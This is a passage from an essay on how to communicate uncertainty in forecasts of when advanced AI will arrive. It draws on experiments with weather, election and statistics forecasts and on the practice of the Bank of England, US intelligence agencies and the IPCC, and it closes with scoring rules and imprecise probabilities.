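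Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, concluded that the benefits of an interval forecast don't depend on an advanced education. When asked separately for the chance of a temperature inside the interval and the chance of one outside it, some participants gave answers that added up to more than 100%. But people who made this mistake didn't consistently make worse decisions.

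Grounds found in all three of her experiments that more numerate people made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. But she found no group that the probabilities seriously harmed, and in the online samples numerate people tended to do better whatever the format, so a simpler forecast wouldn't remove their advantage. They may have been better at the game as a whole, including weighing the cost of salt against the fine.

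### Pictures that people misread

Savelli and Joslyn discovered by accident that people can misread an 80% interval. They had drawn theirs as a bracket, with the forecast temperature in the middle and a prominent key explaining each number. When they asked for the most likely daytime high, some participants gave the number at the top of the bracket. In total, 36% thought the bracket ran from the night-time low at the bottom to the daytime high at the top. These participants made worse decisions about heat and freeze warnings.

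Psychologists call this a deterministic construal error, in which the reader takes a display of uncertainty for a definite statement about something else. Savelli and Joslyn tried to prevent it with broken lines, blurred ends, a sideways bracket and a key inside the forecast. They also drew the real difference between day and night next to the bracket. People kept making the mistake at about the same rate. Some made it even when the forecast was a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, though they had to do arithmetic to reach the wrong answer. When the researchers removed the picture and gave the numbers in words, 94% of people identified the forecast temperatures correctly, and their decisions were as good as with the pictures.

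The best-known case is the "cone of uncertainty" on hurricane maps. The cone widens along the storm's predicted path because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be later. Many people, including some emergency managers, have mistakenly thought it shows the storm growing. Maps with many possible paths reduce this error but introduce another, since people expect more damage if a line happens to cross their location. Telling readers explicitly that the cone's width does not show the storm's size or strength also helped reduce the first error.

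Expertise only partly protects readers from misreading a forecast. In one study, a third of the professional weather forecasters thought darker red on a map meant more rain, when it meant a higher probability of rain.

*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* explains the error as a mental shortcut. People find one definite outcome easier to think about than many possible ones, and they are especially likely to read a picture as showing a single outcome if it resembles something they have seen before.

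Readers may mistake a chart of an AI forecast for a more familiar kind of chart. A cumulative probability curve climbs towards 100% over the years, like a chart of how many households own a new technology, so a reader who sees "76% by January 2037" could easily think that AI will be able to do 76% of jobs by then. An interval from 2027 to 2050 could look like the length of a gradual transition, and the peak of a density curve could look like the year when AI progress is fastest. These are guesses about how readers might err, but misreadings of the hurricane cone suggest that publishers should check for such mistakes before relying on a chart.

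A remedy for misread rain forecasts might also work for AI dates. People often think a 30% chance of rain means rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. They made this mistake less often when the forecast gave both sides, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain. An AI forecast could similarly give "a 76% chance that it arrives by January 2037, and a 24% chance that it doesn't".

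### Election odds

People can also mistake a probability for a different percentage when there is no picture. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed Americans election forecasts that gave either a candidate's expected vote share or the candidate's chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain about who would win, and some confused it with the vote share.

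A candidate's expected vote share and chance of winning can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of a two-party vote, with a standard error of two points. The candidate then has about an 84% chance of winning. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will imagine a landslide, when a fairly ordinary polling error would change the result.

Westwood and his co-authors also ran a game in which voting cost money. Forecasts that showed lopsided chances of winning made players less likely to vote, while forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect. The researchers worried that election forecasts could discourage real voters in the same way.

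Defenders of election forecasts have several answers. Nate Silver, whose site gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance just before the 2016 election, argued in *The Media Has a Probability Problem* (2017) that journalists had treated an uncertain race as nearly settled. On that view, people ignored the warning that the probabilities gave. Defenders also argue that a game with small payments leaves out most of the reasons people vote, such as duty and party loyalty. In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang and colleagues followed 1,327 people during the 2022 American midterm elections and showed them forecasts of real races for governor. The forecasts provoked emotions and increased trust, but only slightly affected people's intentions to take part.

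The evidence that readers confuse percentages is therefore stronger than the evidence of an effect on turnout. That confusion suggests a reason for AI forecasts to state dates and not only probabilities. "An even chance by the end of 2030" and "28% by January 2029" are points on the same curve, but the first seems harder to misread. It keeps the reader's attention on time, which is what the forecast is about, just as a vote-share forecast keeps attention on votes. The second emphasizes a percentage that readers could mistake for a share of something else.

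### What stated uncertainty does to trust

In the road-salting experiments, admitting uncertainty mostly increased trust, though forecasters may fear it will do the opposite. These experiments used weather forecasts, which people know can be wrong, and the participants saw some of them fail. Readers may react differently to uncertainty about a number they had assumed was reliable.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read about figures such as unemployment. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others saw a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The range slightly reduced trust in the figure and hardly affected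 trust in the source, while the verbal statement reduced both more.

Words are also less informative than numbers. When researchers ask people to translate "likely" into a probability, the answers range from 50% to 99%, according to Joslyn and Savelli's review. Answers for "possible" cluster around 5% and 55%. Someone who writes that AI "could possibly arrive by 2030" sounds unsure without telling readers how unsure they are.

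The 2020 experiments used figures about the present, but a later experiment also tested predictions. Kerr and colleagues (2023) ran it with 10,519 people in several countries and reported it in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty around Statistics, on Public Trust*. Numerical ranges around COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered trust in the numbers and had no effect on trust in the source. The results were similar for current figures and predictions.

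In *Acknowledging Uncertainty Impacts Public Acceptance of Climate Scientists' Predictions*, Howe and colleagues (2019) gave a national sample of Americans a sea-level prediction with or without its uncertainty. Adding both a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The benefit of giving both disappeared when participants were also told that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify, a limit that matters more for AI.

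An honest AI timeline often has to admit that its range leaves out some possibilities, such as the event never happening or a deliberate slowdown. If the sea-level result carries over, a forecaster could gain trust by publishing a range with two clear ends, then lose that added trust by explaining what the range leaves out. The forecaster should still explain it, but shouldn't expect readers to trust the forecast more as a result.

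These studies measured trust before anyone knew whether the numbers were right. Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed British adults a government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines, worded in either certain or uncertain terms, and then information that conflicted with it. Trust in the government fell further among those who had read the certain version. A small loss of trust at publication may therefore be worth accepting if it prevents a larger one later.

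### One timeline in seven formats

The table uses Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts to show what a reader could learn from each format. It compares the formats on two questions: how likely such AI is to arrive before January 2029 (28% on his curve), and how likely it is to arrive after January 2037 or never (24%). The 25% and 75% dates are interpolated between known points on the curve.

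| Format | What the reader sees | Before January 2029 | After January 2037, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2030 | no information | no information |
| Two quantiles (10%, 90%) | 2027; after 2050 | 10–90% | 10–90% |
| Three quantiles (adding 50%) | 2027; December 2030; after 2050 | 10–50% | 10–50% |
| Five quantiles (adding 25% and 75%) | 2027; late 2028; December 2030; 2036; after 2050 | 25–50% | 10–25% |
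| 20-dot plot | 20 dots along a line of dates | 6 dots, or 30% | 5 dots, or 25% |
| Cumulative curve | a line rising from zero | about 28% | about 24% |
| US presidential terms | 28%, 35%, 13%, and 24% later | 28% | 24% |

A single year is the easiest format to remember and repeat, and the most tested, because these experiments usually use it as the comparison. If forecasters added "an even chance by the end of", readers would know that both answers are between zero and 50%. That is still a wide range, but the label adds only a few words.

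Two quantiles show that the forecast is very uncertain but not where its middle is. A reader who guessed the middle would probably put it about eight years too late, as the calculation with flat and bell-shaped readings showed. Readers can also focus too much on the ends of the range. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) proposes that people treat an outcome outside a range as a different kind of error from one inside it, not just a larger error. Kokotajlo left a one-in-five chance of arrival outside his 80% interval, so an arrival in 2026 would have been unlikely under his forecast but would not have refuted it.

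Adding the median means readers don't have to guess where the middle is. This format is also the closest to Savelli and Joslyn's temperature forecasts, which gave a best forecast and two limits and worked well as text. But temperature limits are usually about the same distance from the forecast, while Kokotajlo's late limit is much further from his median than his early limit is. The temperature experiments can't show whether readers would understand how lopsided that range is, or that "90% by some date after 2050" leaves room for "never".

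With five quantiles, readers can answer both questions to within 25 percentage points, but they have two more numbers to read. Grounds cites research in which people with weaker numerical skills understood more and made better decisions when they saw less information. The closest format in the bus experiment was a plot of the 50% and 95% intervals, which performed worse than the dots or the cumulative curve. Five dates in a sentence might work better or worse than that plot.

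The dot plot has the best experimental record. On Kokotajlo's curve, six of the 20 dots would fall in the current presidential term, seven in the next, two in the one after that and five later, including at least two after 2050. A chart that stopped at 2050 would need a separate box for "later or never" to show those dots, and the bus experiment had no such box. Readers might also mistake the dots for 20 experts' predictions. The caption could prevent this by explaining that the dots show 20 outcomes one forecaster considers equally likely.

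A cumulative curve keeps the most detail, and a chance of "never" appears as a gap between the line and 100%. The falling version from the bus experiment may suit AI better than the usual rising one, because it looks less like a chart of technological progress. It also shows the chance that readers still have time, which many of them want to know. Someone starting a project that would finish in January 2033 could read off a 37% chance that AI of this kind wouldn't have arrived by then.

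Forecasters who have a model could also draw many of its simulations as separate lines. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* found that plots of this kind led to the smallest errors in people's estimates of probability, while plots that summarised the predictions led people to overestimate. AI Futures Project already runs the simulations it would need. However, readers might give too much weight to whichever line stood out, as people did with hurricane paths.

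Ord's division by presidential term can be written as a sentence, so it avoids the problems with pictures. The four probabilities add up to 100%, and one of them covers late arrival. An American official can see that the milestone could arrive under this president, the next one or a later one nobody has yet considered. The division would be less useful to readers in other countries.

The table makes this format look better than it is, because both questions use dates when a presidential term ends. A reader asked about December 2030 could conclude only that the chance of arrival by then was between 28% and 63%. The format also hides the 10% chance of arrival by some point in 2027, and puts 2038 in the same category as "never". A headline writer could still pick the largest number and report that AI will arrive in the next presidential term, although Kokotajlo's single most likely year, 2028,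 was in the current one. None of the weather or bus experiments tested a division like this, so its advantages are plausible but unproven.

Asking readers which format they prefer wouldn't be a good way to choose one. In one study of climate graphics, how well people thought they understood a chart was almost unrelated to how well they answered questions about it. People also tend to prefer formats they already know, and for AI forecasts that is a single year.

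## What other forecasting professions require

Weather forecasters, central bankers, intelligence analysts and climate scientists also have to decide how much of their uncertainty to publish. None of these professions requires every forecaster to publish a full distribution. The Bank of England has come closest, publishing most of its distribution since the 1990s, but it recently stopped using judgement to adjust the distribution's shape.

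### Weather forecasts

The American Meteorological Society, the professional body for US weather scientists, endorsed probability forecasts in a 2002 statement. Its 2008 update, *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts*, said that ideally every forecast would accurately quantify its uncertainty. The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, held in *Completing the Forecast* (2006) that no forecast is complete without a description of its uncertainty.

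Both bodies based their arguments mainly on how people use forecasts to make decisions. NOAA (2009), the agency that runs the National Weather Service, gave the example of a forecast low of 38°F, or a range of 35–41°F, when there might still be a 20% chance of 30°F or colder. A citrus grower who knew that might protect the crop, but neither forecast would reveal the risk, and the range might even be falsely reassuring.

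Practice lagged behind these recommendations. The National Research Council found that the Weather Service had built its systems around single values, with the chance of rain as the main exception. Some forecasts used vague terms such as "slight chance" instead of numbers. The council recommended that the Weather Service design and test new formats with the people who would use them, rather than prescribing a format itself.

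### The Red River flood of 1997

For weeks before the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997, the Weather Service predicted a peak of 49 feet. The river reached 54.35 feet, according to the US Geological Survey. MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007) reports that 50,000 people had to leave their homes in Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, across the river.

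In February, the Weather Service had issued two conditional forecasts, 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet with normal rain and snow. *Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999) describes how some local people thought the river couldn't rise above 49 feet, some took the two figures as the ends of a range, and others allowed for an error of several feet. A flood in 1979 had peaked at just under 49 feet, so the forecast also sounded like a flood the city had already survived.

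In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver calculated the risk that the single figure left out. The levees could hold back about 51 feet of water, and the Weather Service's past errors implied a margin of about nine feet either side of its 49-foot forecast. Silver put the chance that the river would overtop the levees at about 35%. A bell curve with 90% of outcomes inside that margin gives the same result, and about a one-in-six chance of a peak at least as high as the actual one, so the forecast was a reasonable central estimate. But a city official who took 49 feet as the maximum would have missed the 35% risk and thought the levees had two feet to spare.

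Silver writes that the forecasters left out the uncertainty because they feared the public would lose confidence in them. Residents blamed them anyway when the river rose past 49 feet.

A stated probability might not have saved the city, because raising miles of levees takes time and money. But residents would have had more than a month to buy flood insurance. *Caveant admonitus*, a review of the warning system, found problems at every stage from data collection to the city's response, including the handling of uncertainty. In *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction and decision making*, Morss and Wahl (2007) examined the case using methods from medical and business ethics. They drew attention to who is responsible for how people use a forecast, as well as how forecasters make and explain it.

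After the disaster, the Weather Service began forecasting a range of river heights instead of one number. The Grand Forks Herald considered this a marked improvement, according to Reuters Events' *The good Lord willing and the creek dont rise*.

### How the Bank of England's fan chart works

A fan chart shows past inflation as a line that spreads into shaded bands over the next three years. By 2025, almost three-quarters of 25 central banks surveyed by the Bank for International Settlements published one, according to its *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026).

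In the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the darkest band has a 30% chance of containing inflation in any given quarter. Each pair of lighter bands on either side adds another 30%, so the whole fan covers 90%. The chart doesn't show how far outside the fan the remaining 10% lies, so readers get several quantiles for each quarter but little information about the tails.

The Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set interest rates, used to adjust the fan's width and skew by judgement. To make a lopsided fan, the Bank joined half of one bell curve to half of a wider or narrower one at the mode. If σ₁ is the spread below the mode and σ₂ the spread above it, then

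mean = mode + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁),

and the chance of a result above the mode is σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂). Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a spread of 1 point below and 1.5 points above. The mean is then 2.4%, and there is a 60% chance that inflation will be higher than 2%. Newspapers usually reported the mode, so with a fan like this the published figure would be too low more often than not. AI timelines lean the same way, towards values above the mode.

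A fan chart shows the probability of different values at a fixed date, while an AI timeline shows the probability of different dates for a fixed milestone. Forecasters can convert one into the other. If they drew a fan chart for a measure of AI ability that never falls, the probability above the milestone's level in 2030 would be the chance that the milestone had arrived by then.

### Bernanke's objections

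The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after several years of large errors. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended eliminating the fan charts.

He thought that basing the fans' width on past errors was defensible, though it assumed that the economy and the forecasting process hadn't changed. He objected more to the committee's subsequent adjustments to the width and skew, which seemed to have little or no basis in data and so conveyed "a false sense of precision". The charts were also inconsistent with one another. A wider fan for inflation should affect the fans for unemployment and growth, but working out those links would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical.

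He also found that the charts weren't reaching the public. Most of the journalists and people in financial markets he interviewed thought the charts had little value for communication, and news reports rarely showed them.

Bernanke also wanted the Bank to give its central forecast less prominence. He proposed a regular section on uncertainty, with the record of past errors, a verbal account of the main risks, and scenarios showing what would happen if important assumptions were wrong.

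Bernanke was especially concerned that media reports would leave out a forecast's conditions. The Bank's forecasts assumed that interest rates would follow market prices and, generally, that the government would do only what it had already announced. In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's furlough scheme would end, though most people expected the government to extend it. Bernanke wrote that a forecast the committee doesn't really believe needs explanations "sufficient to penetrate media coverage". Few AI forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown would meet this demanding standard.

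### What the Bank has done since

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations and agreed that fan charts hadn't been an effective way to tell the public about risks. But Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, announced that the Bank would keep the charts "for now", with their width based on past errors. The committee would explain in words which risks it thought were larger, instead of changing the shape of the fan.

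In April 2026, with a war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. By November it had restored the central forecast and its fan charts, alongside two scenarios. The central forecast put inflation at 4.0% in late 2027, compared with 5.5% if energy prices rose sharply again and 3.6% if demand weakened. The Bank gave no probability for either scenario, so a reader can't tell whether 5.5% is a serious risk or a remote one.

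In his speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, defended fan charts. He argued that scenarios can't supply a probability distribution, and that the uncertainty remains even if the Bank stops drawing it: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." He blamed the charts' damaged reputation on poor central forecasts and ad hoc adjustments, not on the idea itself. He also warned that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to treat the middle one as the forecast, and suggested telling the public how likely different scenarios were.

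Taylor's defence has some experimental support. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) found that both experts and the public understood fan charts well. In another experiment, with 1,600 people in Britain, a single figure initially kept inflation expectations slightly closer to the forecast, but after forecast errors, expectations held up better among people who had seen fan charts. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2020), an earlier laboratory study, found that single figures were better for managing expectations. That goal matters more to a central bank, which wants people to expect 2% inflation, than to an AI forecaster who only wants to inform them.

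The newer evidence weakens Bernanke's claim that fan charts communicate badly, although a chart that people understand in an experiment doesn't help them if newspapers don't print it. His criticism of the adjustments is stronger, and the Bank acted on it.

Scenarios do have one advantage over fan charts. The Bank for International Settlements notes that fan charts can't show two separate clusters of outcomes, such as the economy with and without a timely Covid-19 vaccine in 2020. Some AI forecasters similarly expect that current methods will either succeed soon or reach a dead end. A cumulative probability curve can show this as two steep stretches with a flat one between them, but a scenario can also explain why.

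### Intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies had trouble with vague words for probability long before they had a rule about them. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds this meant, and was startled when Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

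The current rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, binds analysts across the US intelligence agencies. When they state a likelihood in words, they must use a fixed scale on which "likely", for example, means 55–80%. They must also explain how confident they are in the basis for the judgement, and mustn't put the confidence level and the likelihood in the same sentence. A forecaster can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might give a 50% chance of AI by 2030 with low confidence, because new evidence could easily change the estimate.

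A likelihood attached to one outcome still doesn't describe the others. In *The Hazards of Single-Outcome Forecasting* (1984), a review of past intelligence failures in the CIA's journal, Armstrong, Leonhart and colleagues argued that analysts had concentrated on the most likely outcome, usually a continuation of existing trends, and had neglected less likely changes that would have mattered more. Directive 203 partly addresses this by asking analysts to assess plausible alternatives, particularly when they forecast trends or when an unlikely event would have a large impact, and both conditions apply to AI timelines.

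Stated probabilities also let researchers check intelligence forecasts. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The analysts' probabilities matched events well and were, if anything, too cautious. The events differed, but pooling them gave enough cases to test the analysts.

### Climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar scale with different boundaries. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" 33–66%. The IPCC rates confidence separately, based on the strength and agreement of the evidence. The table shows Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast in the terms of both official scales.

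| Arrival by | Probability | US intelligence term | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some point in 2027 | 10% | very unlikely | very unlikely |
| January 2029 | 28% | unlikely | unlikely |
| December 2030 | 50% | roughly even chance | about as likely as not |
| January 2033 | 63% | likely | about as likely as not |
| January 2037 | 76% | likely | likely |

Intelligence analysts and IPCC authors define "likely" differently, so an analyst could use the word for arrival by January 2033 but an IPCC author couldn't. AI forecasters have no common scale, so readers had no definition to consult when Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027.

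Readers can misread probability words even when a published scale defines them. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant. In a study across 24 countries, published in 2014, people gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended for both "very likely" and "very unlikely". Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their answers closer to the official meanings. In an earlier experiment, letting people consult the scale separately had helped much less. An AI forecaster who wants readers to take a 10% chance as 10% should therefore print the number next to the word.

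The IPCC's guidance also asks authors to give a full distribution or a set of quantiles where the evidence allows, and encourages them to describe the tails, because an unlikely outcome can have very large effects. In its 2013 report, the panel declined to give a best estimate of how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled, because different lines of evidence disagreed. The report gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C and called less than 1°C extremely unlikely and more than 6°C very unlikely, so journalists had no single official number to quote from it. The 2021 report, with better evidence, gave a best estimate of 3°C.

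### Manski's case against certainty

The economist Charles Manski, who also studied professional forecasters' single predictions, has criticised what he calls "incredible certitude" in policy analysis since a 2011 article in *The Economic Journal*. He argues that an analyst can reach a more precise conclusion from the same data only by making stronger assumptions, which are less believable. An official who sees only the precise conclusion can't tell how much of it came from the assumptions, and may commit everything to one policy when it would be safer to divide resources between several or wait for more evidence.

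One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws. In March 2010 it estimated that President Obama's health-care reform would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. The result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to a complicated law.

Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two analysts reach precise but contradictory answers. In the 1990s one study found that attacking cocaine production abroad was a poor use of money, and another found that it was cost-effective. A committee that Manski chaired concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy. Two AI forecasters who announce 2028 and 2045 without stating their assumptions leave the public in a similar position.

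The usual objection to publishing a range is that officials want one number. Manski retells a story, possibly invented, in which President Lyndon Johnson tells an economist, "Ranges are for cattle." A more serious objection is that Congress's budget rules need a single figure for each law, and an agreed figure from a neutral office prevents each party from using its own. No such procedure depends on AI timelines, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

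Manski's argument doesn't necessarily support publishing a full distribution, because an exact probability for every year is also a precise conclusion that depends on strong assumptions. He has praised the Bank of England's fan charts, but much of his own work gives only upper and lower limits that follow from assumptions most people would accept. The November 2026 forecast of a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts before 2028 has a similar form. But very weak assumptions about AI may give limits, such as 5–95%, that are too wide to help anyone decide anything.

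### Which conditions AI forecasting meets

The rules differ partly because the professions work under different conditions.

| Field | Does the event repeat? | Can anyone check calibration? | Are the users known? | Is there an official duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Daily | Yes, within days | Some, such as growers and city officials | Public service, but the uncertainty guidance is advisory |
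| Central banking | Every quarter | Yes, over years | Markets, government and the public | The law requires publication, but not a fan chart |
| Intelligence | Rarely, but there are many forecasts | Yes, if analysts state probabilities | Yes, mostly officials | Yes, a binding directive |
| Climate | Mostly not | Slowly, and only in part | Governments, and a wide public | Official guidance for authors |
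| AI timelines | No | Only on shorter-term forecasts | Mostly not | None |

When events repeat, forecasters can calculate a distribution from their past errors. The National Weather Service could have done this for the Red River, and the Bank of England does it for inflation. Doctors can estimate survival times from earlier patients, but AI forecasters have no earlier cases of the milestone they are predicting. Bernanke's criticism of judgemental adjustments therefore applies more strongly to AI forecasts, where judgement determines most of the distribution, but AI forecasters can't use the Bank's solution of relying on past errors.

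Calibration is partly checkable. Forecasters can publish probabilities for many nearer events, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, and let others score them, as Mandel and Barnes did for intelligence analysts. A good record would be a reason to trust someone's forecast for next year. It would be much weaker support for a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, because nobody can collect enough results from forecasts that far ahead.

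When forecasters know their users, they can often give the one probability that matters to them. Grand Forks needed to know the chance that the river would rise above 51 feet, and a citrus grower needs to know the chance of a damaging freeze. Martin Weale, then a member of the Bank's committee, said in the speech *Uncertain uncertainty* that companies insuring people against living longer than expected worry much more about unexpectedly low death rates than about high ones. Readers of an AI timeline include ministers, students and investors, so no single quantile suits them all.

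Official duties help mainly by making reporting standards enforceable. An intelligence agency can send back a report that uses "likely" for a 40% chance, and IPCC reports go through several rounds of review. Nobody can enforce such standards on AI forecasts. Securities law restricts what companies may tell investors, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a probability distribution over AI arrival dates.

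Climate science is the closest match to AI forecasting, because climate scientists also make long-range judgements about events that won't repeat, for readers they mostly don't know. The IPCC's rules on stating likelihood, rating the evidence and describing the tails don't depend on a long record of past cases. But the IPCC has hundreds of authors, and well-established physics limits what they can reasonably conclude. The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people, who choose most of the inputs themselves.

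## Should AI forecasters publish the full distribution?

Since nobody can enforce a reporting standard on AI forecasters, any duty to publish more than a year has to come from the effect their forecasts have on readers. People who believe in such a duty could mean any of these claims:

- Forecasters should never give a date without a range.
- Forecasters should always make the full distribution available, if only through a link.
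- Forecasters should always put the full distribution first, so that nobody sees the date without it.

A forecaster can meet one of these without meeting another. Anyone could look up Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve, but most newspaper readers saw only a year. The AI Futures Project admitted a similar lapse with its old medians and new mode, which were available but not put first.

### Misleading people with a true date

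A forecaster who says "four years", knowing that the audience will wrongly take this to mean "three to five", arguably deceives them while telling the truth. An estate agent does this by telling a buyer that a house hasn't flooded in four years, knowing that it flooded five years ago.

Forecasters can reply that nobody is responsible for every misreading, and that Ord had no data showing that people interpret a date so narrowly. This defence is fair for someone naming a date for the first time, but weaker for someone who has seen newspapers report a most likely year as a firm prediction, especially when the remedy is as simple as writing "an even chance by 2030".

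The same standard applies to charts. In the weather experiments, more than a third of people misread the bracket around a temperature, so a forecaster who leads with an untested chart can also expect to leave some readers with a false belief. The best format for avoiding this is the one people misread least, which may be a sentence with two or three dates.

### Plans that need different parts of the curve

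Ord used his own forecast to decide whether writing another book was worthwhile. He reckoned that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including planning it, selling it to a publisher, writing it and waiting for people to read it. He gave transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The book therefore kept about 80% of the value it would have had if there were no chance of transformative AI arriving in that time.

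An author who knew only a median would have to treat it as a deadline. Ord's median was 2038, so a book that paid off in 2031 would seem perfectly safe. With Kokotajlo's median of December 2030, the same book would seem worthless. But on Kokotajlo's curve it would still have almost a 50% chance of being in time. (The two forecasts have different milestones, which this comparison ignores.)

Suppose the book, if it came out in time, would do twice as much good as a project that pays off within months. Its expected value would then be 1.6 times the quick project's on Ord's forecast, but slightly less than the quick project's on Kokotajlo's. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, complains that people drop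 promising projects because the returns might not peak until 2029, as if work that finishes after the median date counted for nothing.

Whether an emergency plan is worth preparing depends on the early tail instead. Suppose a plan costs one unit to prepare and prevents ten units of harm if AI arrives within two years. It is worth preparing if the chance of that is above 10%. Of the curves compared earlier with a median five years away, the normal curve gives 7% and the lognormal curve 22%, so the plan is worthwhile only under the lognormal curve. An official therefore learns almost nothing from the median about whether to prepare. The median is enough for the author of the five-year book, which has a 50% chance of being in time under both curves.

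Forecasters can't list every reader's cut-off date in advance, which is a good reason to make the full distribution available. They don't need to put it first for this purpose, because a reader who needs it, such as an official planning for an emergency, can follow a link.

### Keeping score

A distribution also lets outsiders measure how well the forecaster did. One common measure, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and the score falls as that probability shrinks.

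Suppose two forecasters both have a median at the end of 2030, but one is confident and the other unsure. For each of five possible outcomes, the table shows the probability each forecaster gives it and the score each would get if it occurred.

| Milestone arrives | Confident forecaster | Score | Unsure forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 2% | −3.91 | 20% | −1.61 |
| 2028–2030 | 48% | −0.73 | 30% | −1.20 |
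| 2031–2035 | 45% | −0.80 | 15% | −1.90 |
| 2036–2050 | 4% | −3.22 | 15% | −1.90 |
| After 2050, or never | 1% | −4.61 | 20% | −1.61 |

The confident forecaster scores better if the milestone arrives between 2028 and 2035, and much worse otherwise. If both had published only their median, each would have given 50% to arrival by the end of 2030 and 50% to a later date or never, so both would score −0.69 whatever happened. An outsider could instead count the years between the median and the actual date, but the two would still tie, and this method would fail if the milestone never arrived.

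The logarithmic score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. If the unsure forecaster's probabilities are right, reporting them gives an expected score of −1.57, while copying the confident forecaster's would lower it to −2.53. Readers can also score the forecasts before the milestone is reached. If 2027 ended without it, the confident forecaster, who gave that outcome a 98% chance, would score −0.02, and the unsure one, who gave it 80%, would score −0.22.

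A forecast of a single milestone gets only one final score, which could be mostly luck, so scores on nearer events matter too. For example, the August 2026 model that Lifland and colleagues used gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup they later inferred from METR's report, so it would score below −3.2 on that prediction.

Grading a scenario is a cruder check. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, averaging over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered these figures a worse indicator. None of these figures shows how surprised the forecasters should have been, because the scenario gave no probability for slower progress.

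### Is one curve too precise?

Some critics object that published distributions for AI forecasts imply more knowledge than forecasters have. In an exchange with AI Futures forecasters, one critic argued that forecasters have little reason to trust exact intuitions about AGI because nothing like it has happened before, they get little feedback, and well-informed people still disagree.

The critic objects to how precise the curves are, not how narrow. A forecaster can spread probability over a century and still claim to know exactly how much belongs to each year. Suppose someone building a model is choosing the median of some input, and forty and fifty seem equally right. The critic would keep both values and everything between them, which produces a set of curves and turns each probability into a range. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities. A forecaster who uses them can still reject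 some answers. The critic, for example, thought AI was moving too fast for 2060 to be a reasonable median for AGI.

For example, suppose a forecaster thinks an exponential curve is about right but can't narrow its median down further than four to eight years. On an exponential curve with median m, the chance of arrival within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

The chance of arrival within two years is then 29% if the median is four years and 16% if it is eight, so an honest forecaster would give a range of 16–29%.

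One reply was that this objection would rule out giving a median for any unprecedented event, although forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented ones. The critic answered that their record shows only that people can forecast some things with some precision, and that it isn't clear how far this extends to AGI. One of the AI Futures authors agreed that nobody could estimate the inputs very precisely, but still thought the work valuable because it gave people a framework for thinking about timelines and showed the reasoning more openly than a forecast without numbers would. The critic replied that, in that case, reporting an imprecise forecast would be more transparent.

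The critic seems right about this. The author's reply justifies building and publishing the model, but doesn't explain why the result should be one curve.

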